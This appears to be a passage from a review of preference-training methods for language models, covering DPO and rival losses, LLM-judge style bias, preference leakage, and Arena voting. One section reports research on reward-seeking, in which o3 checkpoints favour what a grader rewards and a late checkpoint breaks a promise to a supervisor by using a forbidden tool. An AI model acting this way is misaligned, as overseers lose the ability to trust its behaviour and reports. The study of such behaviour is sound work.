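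Tuning helped some methods that usually do badly. ORPO's original one-stage form scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then used only ORPO's preference term, it scored 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. In their main setup, adding and tuning a β in ORPO's loss raised the score by another 3.5 points. In Qu and colleagues' results for a similar model, ORPO scored 6.4%, less than SFT alone.

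IPO's results changed just as much. Meng and colleagues had trained Mistral 7B on the same two datasets, and IPO scored 11.8%, behind DPO's 15.1% and SimPO's 21.5%. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' version, IPO scored 24.5% and SimPO 23.1%. But SimPO still led IPO on Arena-Hard, by 22.3% to 15.9%, so the better method depends on the benchmark even after tuning.

These are the tuned results for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. The 95% interval for each preference-trained model's score extends about 1.5 to 2 points either way.

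| Method | Type of loss | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% |
| SFT only | – | 2.6% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's separately, even when the model already orders them correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this takes up capacity the model could use for harder pairs.

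All four pairwise methods scored above all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70, because eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. With a 3B model the results overlapped, and on a simple summarisation task nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons.

Within the pairwise group, SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, and their intervals overlap. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. That conclusion is slightly too strong given SimPO's results on Arena-Hard, but the differences are much smaller than in the papers that introduced the methods.

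They chose each method's best settings by its scores on the same benchmarks used for the comparison, which makes every score somewhat too high. They also tried only one learning rate for SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B. As a check, they averaged the scores of each method's three best settings on AlpacaEval 2, and the pairwise methods still scored higher.

Equal tuning budgets can also be unfair if the search leaves out some algorithms' best settings. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned 17 algorithms with the same search, which covered three values for each of three settings. They carried out more than 3,500 training runs on 2B models. The best group included DPO, IPO, the simple reinforcement learning methods REINFORCE and GRPO, and a method that trains the model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. But many algorithms did best at the lowest learning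 rate tested, so an even lower one might have suited them better. The win rates came from 200 prompts and a judge that was right about 70% of the time. Sampling error alone is up to seven points either way, so the results can separate good methods from bad ones but can't rank the good ones.

The same caution applies outside chat. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on writing product reviews in the style of particular users, and none consistently beat DPO at matching the wording of the real reviews.

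### Data, reward model and algorithm

If the choice of loss matters less than method papers suggest, other parts of the training may matter more. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, kept DPO fixed and changed only the preference pairs. All the datasets used the same 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, but the answers came from different models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were:

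| Preference pairs | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B's answers, ranked by a reward model | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| One answer each from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, ranked by a reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same pairs, with Gemma's answer always preferred | 13.3% | 10.3% |

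The choice of data changed the score by 9 points for the larger model and 14 for the smaller one. The last two rows use identical answers and differ only in the labels. The reward model had chosen Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, so the labels changed for about three pairs in ten. This alone lowered the smaller model's score by nearly ten points. Huang and Goyal found that models trained on the last dataset had learned differences in style between Gemma and Mistral, such as the use of emoji.

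They included some datasets one would expect to work badly, so the range overstates what a developer would gain by switching between two sensible datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also kept DPO fixed, and found that a small selection of good pairs from several public datasets beat larger datasets used whole. When two papers report different scores for DPO, the data may explain more of the difference than the loss does.

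Evidence is mixed on whether a stronger reward model improves results. Meng and colleagues got significantly better results when they replaced the small model that ranked their training answers with a stronger one. But a 2024 post in the AI newsletter Interconnects describes a team that used a 70B reward model for a 13B model and saw scores rise on only some benchmarks. A better reward model may help most when it chooses the pairs for DPO, since any mistake there stays in the data throughout training.

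The most studied comparison of training algorithms is between DPO and PPO. The team in the Interconnects post gained 1.2 points on its overall evaluation when it switched from DPO to PPO with the same data. According to the post, these PPO models had high length-controlled AlpacaEval scores but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports a clearer win for PPO, which beat DPO in every experiment on dialogue and code. It attributes PPO's success to using large batches, rescaling the estimated advantage of each answer, and slowly updating the reference model toward the model being trained. Spangher and colleagues put DPO but not PPO in their top group. Their search included only one setting specific to PPO, so they may have tested a weaker version of it.

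Besides using a different loss, PPO learns from fresh answers during training, which ordinary DPO doesn't. Spangher and colleagues' version of DPO shared this advantage because it collected new preferences during training. In Li's experiments on the 1.5B model, a method that learned from its own new answers beat ordinary DPO by nearly nine points on GSM8K, but the gap was less than a tenth of a point on a harder maths test. Part of an algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore come from fresh data, and it may not extend beyond the kind of task used in training.

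### When the judge is related to the training data

An otherwise fair comparison can be biased if the judge is connected to the models it scores. One example is self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own writing, which Arena measured. Preference leakage is less direct, because the judge is related to the model that labelled the training data. The two may be the same model or come from the same family, or one may have been trained on the other's output. The new model picks up the labeller's preferences in training, and a judge with similar preferences then gives it higher scores.

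Much of the evidence for DPO and its rivals comes from models that were trained on grades from one version of GPT-4 and then judged by another. GPT-4 graded the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the official judge on AlpacaEval 2. A model trained on those grades may have learned to write better answers, or answers that GPT-4 in particular rates highly, and we can't tell which from the win rate.

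Leakage is mostly a problem for comparisons between preference training and SFT, because the SFT model never saw the labels. Methods trained on the same labels all benefit, but they may not benefit equally, since a method that fits the labels more closely will pick up more of the labeller's quirks. That method could then win by a larger margin than people would give it, or win when people would prefer its rival.

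To measure leakage, one needs two labellers and two judges. Suppose models A and B each label the same pairs, a developer trains one model on each set of labels, and A and B each judge both results. If $G_{AB}$ is the gain over SFT with A's labels and B as judge, and so on, then

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{G_{AA} + G_{BB}}{2} - \frac{G_{AB} + G_{BA}}{2}$$

If the gains are 10 and 9 points when the labeller and judge match, and 6 and 5 when they don't, the averages are 9.5 and 5.5, so leakage adds four points to a matched result. Comparing the averages cancels out overall differences in labeller quality and judge leniency. Repeating the experiment for DPO and SimPO would show whether leakage also changes which one ranks higher.

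Qu and colleagues changed the judge on Arena-Hard but kept the same labels, so this is only part of such a test. Every preference-trained model fell below SFT, as one would expect if leakage had produced the original gains. But GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model and might share some of GPT-4's preferences, so leakage is at best a partial explanation.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also repeated their comparison without a judge, using maths problems with answers that a program can check. Pairwise and pointwise methods did about equally well on a 7B model, but pairwise methods did consistently better on a 14B one. A judge's preferences can't explain that result, so the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is more credible than the ranking of methods within each type.

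## When the score rises, do answers become more correct and safer?

A preference benchmark has no answer key, so a model's win rate can rise while it gets more things wrong. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, checked for this by comparing Arena-Hard scores with scores on tests that have known answers. They combined 19 such tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions in three groups:

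- World knowledge has about 22,550 questions. More than half come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the rest include maths, coding and reasoning puzzles.
- Instruction following has 740 prompts, many with requirements that a program can check.
- Safety has about 129,000 questions on matters such as harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into answering them, and social stereotypes.

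### What DPO changed

Feuer and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B models, trained by SFT on three different datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. They give 95% intervals for the three SOS-Bench scores but not for Arena-Hard. Combining the intervals before and after DPO gives a margin of error for each change: about 0.7 points for knowledge, 5 for instruction following and 0.4 for safety. An asterisk marks a change larger than its margin.

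| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0*) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8*) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0*) | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8*) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6*) | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) |

World knowledge fell in all three cases. A fall of 1.8 points means about 400 fewer correct answers. The instruction-following results could all be noise, including the 2-point loss for UltraChat. Safety clearly improved for Magpie, so a rising win rate can come with a real gain in safety. The UltraChat row is less reliable because a second table in the same paper lists different scores. In that table, the model's safety score after DPO is 46.8, which would be a loss, and its Arena-Hard score before DPO is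 4.4, which would double the Arena-Hard gain.

The choice of SFT data mattered more than DPO. The Magpie model with DPO had a 40.8% win rate on Arena-Hard, compared with 4.3% for the Tulu model without DPO. But the Tulu model scored higher in all three groups of SOS-Bench, whose tests have answer keys, by 3.7 points on knowledge, 5.3 on instruction following and 1.7 on safety.

Feuer and colleagues also compared preference training methods, all applied to the UltraChat model:

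| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

Ranking the five methods by either knowledge or instruction following almost exactly reverses their order on Arena-Hard. If the rankings were unrelated, a reversal this close to perfect would occur about 4% of the time. Some of the gaps between methods are tiny, though, and the order may not hold on other tests. In Li's maths comparison, ORPO again had the highest average, but IPO also finished ahead of DPO.

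None of the five methods improved every score. ORPO came close, but its safety score fell by almost five points. Huang and colleagues' Llama model, trained with length-corrected rewards, also came close, losing less than a point on other benchmarks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved verified skills more than DPO did. Feuer and colleagues found that all three SOS-Bench scores rose with larger SFT datasets, and that Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't. The breadth of the data also mattered. A model trained on 400,000 maths examples scored 3.3% on maths, while one trained on four million examples of many kinds scored 10.7%. UltraFeedback, the DPO dataset, has only about 60,000 pairs, so it is not surprising that the models gained few new skills from DPO.

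### How far the result extends

The intervals account for the choice of questions but not for randomness in training. Two SFT models that different teams trained on UltraChat differed by 4.4 points on LiveBench, one of the 19 tests. That difference is larger than any of the knowledge losses. The losses are still unlikely to be due to chance alone, since all three models lost knowledge after DPO.

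All three models had eight billion parameters and learned from the same preference dataset. Feuer and colleagues point out that a 2022 study found such losses only in small models. They didn't test larger models, so the result may not apply to today's leading ones.

They treat world knowledge as a measure of honesty, on the grounds that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model can honestly admit that it doesn't know something, and a knowledgeable model can still mislead. They also treat instruction following as helpfulness, although following a request to the letter doesn't always help the user. About 3% of the questions in the safety score come from a test that gives credit for wrong answers about hazardous subjects, so a model can look safer because it has lost knowledge.

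The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that judges' preferences don't correlate with these concrete measures. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, a collection of standard tests from Stanford. With only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

### Why a judge might miss the loss

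Feuer and colleagues think judges give too much weight to style. To test this, they asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. The figure was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

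They then damaged the answers of the Magpie model with DPO in four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One factual error | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained an error, and to below 2 if its tone were rude.

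The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sarcastic version changed far more of the answer than the factual error did. One answer explained how to build a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDF files. For the factual error, the researchers changed a single line so that the answer recommended formatting the data inconsistently. For the sarcastic version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the whole answer to annoy the reader, adding remarks such as "Shocking, I know." The judge was also told to look for a friendly tone, so it was right to penalize the sarcasm. A fairer test would compare an answer containing one rude sentence with an answer containing one false sentence.

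The instructions may also have made errors harder to detect, because they didn't tell the judge to write its own answer first, as Arena-Hard usually does. Feuer and colleagues found that removing this step hardly changed the ranking of models, but a judge could still need it to catch a single wrong line. Even so, a 13% loss is small if the error would mislead someone who followed the advice. In a separate test, adding genuine references to the answers lowered the score by nearly half, often because the judge treated them as unnecessary.

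The correlations don't prove that style decides the verdict either. A judge could pick a winner on other grounds and then give it high marks for everything. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of something like this in four judges on Arena-Hard. When the researchers ranked models separately by each of the five criteria, most pairs of rankings correlated above 0.93. The judges were hardly distinguishing a correct answer from a complete or stylish one, so a high mark for correctness is weak evidence of correctness in particular.

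They also tested whether the five marks could account for the overall verdict on each pair of answers, using the regression

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on pair $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the mark for criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is that criterion's weight, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the marks leave unexplained. If a judge followed the criteria consistently, $\varepsilon_i$ would be small. But the marks left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. With its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek's figure rose to about 90%. Allowing the criteria to interact explained only a few points more.

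Arena-Hard usually converts the judge's verdicts into one strength score per model. After that conversion, the five criteria explained almost all the variation. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Part of this effect is ordinary averaging, which cancels out random errors but not a consistent bias toward long, polite answers.

### Newer judges

These experiments used judges from 2025 or earlier. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran a related test on Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. One set of instructions told the judge to put factual and technical accuracy first, even when the other answer was more helpful. GPT-4.1 mini's score barely moved, from 53.5 to 53.0. The verdict (win, loss or tie) changed on 26.9% of prompts, but it also changed on 21.2% when Yorke reran the usual instructions.

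Perhaps GPT-4.1 already gave accuracy a lot of weight, or perhaps it couldn't judge accuracy well enough for the new instructions to matter. The two models may also have made about the same number of mistakes. Yorke had no answer key for most of the prompts, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show a problem for developers who use a judge to label training pairs, since many labels would change if they asked the judge again.

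A correctness rate from one LLM judge is hard to compare with a rate from another, even if both judges are about equally accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge 600 answers as right or wrong. Changing a judge's design rarely affected its accuracy but did affect its leniency. More detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

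In some areas, style still seems to mislead recent models. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and other models judge conversations between several people. The models' agreement with human judges was close to chance. They preferred lines that sounded like a chatbot to natural dialogue, which is especially bad when the task is to imitate ordinary conversation. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites other recent work in which LLM judges overlooked edits that should have changed the verdict and accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support.

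None of these studies repeats the test with one factual error per answer. Current judges may well penalize such errors more than GPT-4o-mini did, but measuring the difference would take a new experiment.

### Which skills suffer

A single average can hide a large loss. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4B Qwen model on preference pairs about company filings and then tested three skills with 160 questions each. The training used a version of DPO that averages over tokens, as SimPO does, with an SFT term to keep preferred answers likely. Averaged over eight random seeds, the changes in accuracy were:

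- a loss of 0.6 points at copying a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date into a fixed format
- a loss of 3.5 points at writing a correctly formatted request to a software tool
- a loss of 30 points at sorting requests into five categories by giving only the category's name.

Yuan decided in advance to call a skill preserved only if the loss was reliably smaller than five points, which is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference. Only the first skill met it.

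In about two thirds of the training pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of around 200 words. The sorting task required only a label, so the model may have lost that skill because training pushed it towards detailed analysis. Three tasks are too few to confirm this, and Yuan didn't measure the model's win rate. But the explanation is plausible, and if it's right, the same change in style could raise the model's win rate with a judge and break software that needs a short, exact reply.

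Changes of style can also make a skill look lost when it isn't. Partway through training, Yuan's model scored only 62% on the copying task because it wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Its accuracy was 99% once the scoring program accepted both. Feuer and colleagues had a similar problem with a Mistral 7B model, whose LiveBench average fell from 14.1% to 3.8% when they used the wrong template to mark the turns of the conversation. Some of the knowledge loss in SOS-Bench could therefore come from correct answers in an unexpected format. Format can't explain every loss elsewhere, since Lamparth and colleagues traced a fall in factual accuracy to a length penalty.

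Training for accuracy can also conflict with a judge's preferences. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes making preference pairs by sampling ten answers to each prompt and checking their claims. The more accurate answers tended to be shorter, because they left out false statements, and DPO on these pairs produced much shorter answers. When Feuer and colleagues shortened answers as far as possible, the Arena-Hard score fell by 63%. A method that made a model more accurate by cutting doubtful claims might therefore score lower than one that kept them.

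The same goes for safety if the preference data doesn't reward it. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested models for toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy after RLHF on general preferences. Training often made the models worse on these measures. The Magpie model's gain in safety shows that this isn't inevitable.

### When the model learns what the grader wants

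Training may reward the wrong features of an answer, but a capable model could also learn to infer what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one of their examples, a model asked for a random odd number answered 4 when stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

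Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the user want the same thing, because the model behaves well either way. Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos according to which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure is

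$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has style $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ wants that style and the other party $D$ doesn't, and in the second term the reverse holds. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

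They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those parties against each other, the gap changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, although the trend was weak or mixed on some tests.

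The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives a more worrying example. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
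|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded results, so that belief didn't make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was honest, when its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

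The method passed one important check. Højmark and colleagues tried it on another model, gpt-oss-120b, using a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap was 86 points for the cheating version and 33 for the original. But a version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The method is probably better at showing how a model changes during training than at showing whether it puts the grader's or the user's wishes first.

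If preference training has a similar effect, a model could do well with any judge whose preferences it can predict, and its win rate would be weaker evidence of how it behaves with users. The o3 study doesn't test this. It covers a single training run, and its invented documents describe graders that score code, while the judges in preference benchmarks compare chat answers. Running the same test on DPO or RLHF would require checkpoints from before and after preference training, and documents describing judges whose preferences conflict with the user's.

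## Do benchmark gains predict which model people vote for?

The best evidence that preference benchmarks reflect people's choices comes from comparing two leaderboards. Dubois and colleagues ranked 38 finished models by their AlpacaEval scores and by their ratings from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.94 using AlpacaEval's raw win rate and 0.98 using its length-controlled win rate.

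An automatic test that costs about $10 per model can rank finished models in almost the same order as a very large number of voters. The benefit of length control is less certain, because a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Why close models are harder to rank

AlpacaEval's leaderboard includes both Alpaca 7B, with a length-controlled win rate of 5.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 50%. Even a crude test can rank models that far apart, but papers on training methods compare variants of one model, which often score within a few points of each other.

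Suppose a benchmark score equals the win rate that people would give a model, plus a random error. If the true win rates have a standard deviation of $s$ across the models and the error has a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation between the score and the truth is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With an error of 2 points and a spread of 10 points, the correlation is 0.98. It falls to 0.60 if the same benchmark, with the same error, scores variants of one model whose true win rates have a spread of only 1.5 points. If scores are normally distributed, the benchmark orders 94% of pairs correctly in the first case and 70% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

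A spread of 1.5 points is realistic for good training methods. The Arena-Hard scores of the four pairwise methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned on Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, some of which was noise.

The formula also assumes that errors are random. Adding prompts won't correct a consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for length.

### Putting trained copies of one model to a vote

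In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a much more direct test to find out which measures of a reward model predict whether people will like the language model trained with it. Their work produced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for reward models.

They first tested reward models on 16,038 Arena votes between answers from 20 models. Accuracy was the share of votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model scored the voter's choice higher. They also ranked the 20 models by each reward model's scores and calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the voters'.

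Next, Frick and colleagues used nine of the reward models for training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and all nine reward models scored the same answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one in a pair, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using DPO with the same settings.

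The nine copies were on Arena for six days in September 2024, along with the original and two other Llama models. These twelve models were compared only with each other. About 6,120 people cast 12,190 votes, and each model appeared in roughly 2,000 of the comparisons. The 95% intervals for the ratings extend about ten points either way.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on single votes | Correlation with voters' ranking of 20 models | Arena rating of the trained copy |
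|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

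The best copy's 38-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between the two. That copy also came within 12 points of Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times its size. With style control, its lead over the original shrinks to 32 points, so length and formatting seem to account for about a sixth of the gain. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original.

A reward model's accuracy on single votes was the best predictor of how people would rate the copy trained with it. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. The overall accuracies in the table give a correlation of 0.71. A reward model's ability to rank 20 models had almost no correlation with people's ratings (−0.05).

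Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is the clearest example. It came closest of the nine to reproducing the voters' ranking but was the least accurate on single votes, where even a baseline that scored answers by length did better, at 59.8%. Training with Skywork-Gemma's choices brought no improvement that voters could see.

This makes sense because averaging over thousands of answers cancels many mistakes, so a reward model can rank models well even if it often chooses the wrong answer. DPO learns from the individual choices, including the mistakes, and here both answers in every pair came from the same model. Frick and colleagues suggest in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their post about the benchmark, that accuracy matters more for training and Spearman's correlation more for ranking finished models.

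LLM judges can also rank models well while often disagreeing with individual votes. With Arena-Hard's instructions, GPT-4o ranked the 20 models with a correlation of 0.96 but agreed with only 67.7% of individual votes. When people had chosen the shorter answer, it agreed 52.7% of the time, which is close to chance. A judge like this could reproduce Arena's leaderboard and still pick the worse of two training methods, especially if the better method led to shorter answers.

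Some popular measures were negatively correlated with the trained copy's rating. Among these nine reward models, for example, higher RewardBench scores went with lower ratings. Accuracy at choosing correct answers to problems with an answer key was a useful predictor, particularly for maths, though weaker than accuracy on votes.

Nine reward models are very few for comparing predictors. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the interval for the correlation of −0.05 runs from about −0.7 to 0.6. Frick and colleagues also tried dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, so the highest correlation is probably an overestimate.

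The experiment shows that people can detect differences between copies of one 8B model, given about 2,000 votes on each copy. But it held the training method fixed and varied the reward model, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer SimPO to DPO. It also used the reward model's score as the predictor, rather than the trained copy's win rate on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

### When accuracy and output quality come apart

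In a synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. The correlation was positive but weak, and language models trained with equally accurate reward models could differ a lot in quality.

The gap may be larger when developers try to match one particular user's taste. Training a separate model for each user costs too much, so developers often leave the language model unchanged and use a personal reward model to steer it as it writes. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compared reward models' accuracy with how well the steered language model could tell a user's preferred answers from rejected ones. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was between 0.08 and 0.31. Without ties, this means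 that the two rankings agree on 54% to 65.5% of pairs.

The same study compared the models' writing with text the users had written. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced output of almost identical quality. For language models with at least three billion parameters, putting examples of the user's preferences in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models. The quality measure included ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, so it could miss an improvement that the user would notice.

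A better test set may make benchmark scores more predictive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' scores on its benchmark correlate significantly more strongly with the quality of the answers they help produce than scores on earlier benchmarks do. The correlation was stronger both when the reward model picked the best of several answers and when developers used it for PPO training.

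### Who votes, and on what?

Arena's voters are whoever visits the site, and they choose what to ask. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the median voter voted once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's users as leaning towards developers and their prompts as including many puzzles and maths problems. One set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with the non-English share rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

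Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited voters instead of relying on visitors. All three work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. Their leaderboard, HUMAINE, draws on 23,404 people in the US and UK, selected by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities.

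Rankings varied most by age. Within age groups, a model's rank among the 28 models differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

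Some of these shifts must be noise. Each group supplied roughly 2,000 comparisons, or about 140 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the groups were similar in size, so noise alone doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found substantial disagreement between groups in LMArena's votes.

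HUMAINE compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether younger and older people would disagree about DPO and SimPO. If they did, an average could hide it. A method that won 60% of votes from younger people and 50% from an equal number of older people would have a 55% win rate, even though older people as a group didn't prefer it.

HUMAINE participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary chat may give people little evidence about which model is more trustworthy, so a method that improved trustworthiness might gain very few votes. HUMAINE's conversations were longer than many on Arena, but the study paid its participants to chat, and they may not have needed the answers.

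### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Even if votes measure people's preferences well, a developer can choose which version of a model to submit for voting, as Meta did with its special version of Llama 4 Maverick. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, this version responded to a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emoji instead of a simple answer. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it has a commercial interest in showing that expert labels are better than public votes.

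Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, published their criticism of Arena in April 2025. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. Developers could withdraw variants that did badly, and the paper found that only some companies used this option. Cohere had a stake in this because it competes on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed its models too rarely.

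If all the variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of $s$, the highest of $N$ ratings will exceed the true value by

$$\text{expected excess} = s \cdot m_N$$

on average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 11 points, the excess is 6, 17 and 22 points. The nine copies in Frick and colleagues' experiment differed by only 44 points from best to worst, so an excess of 22 could easily change their order.

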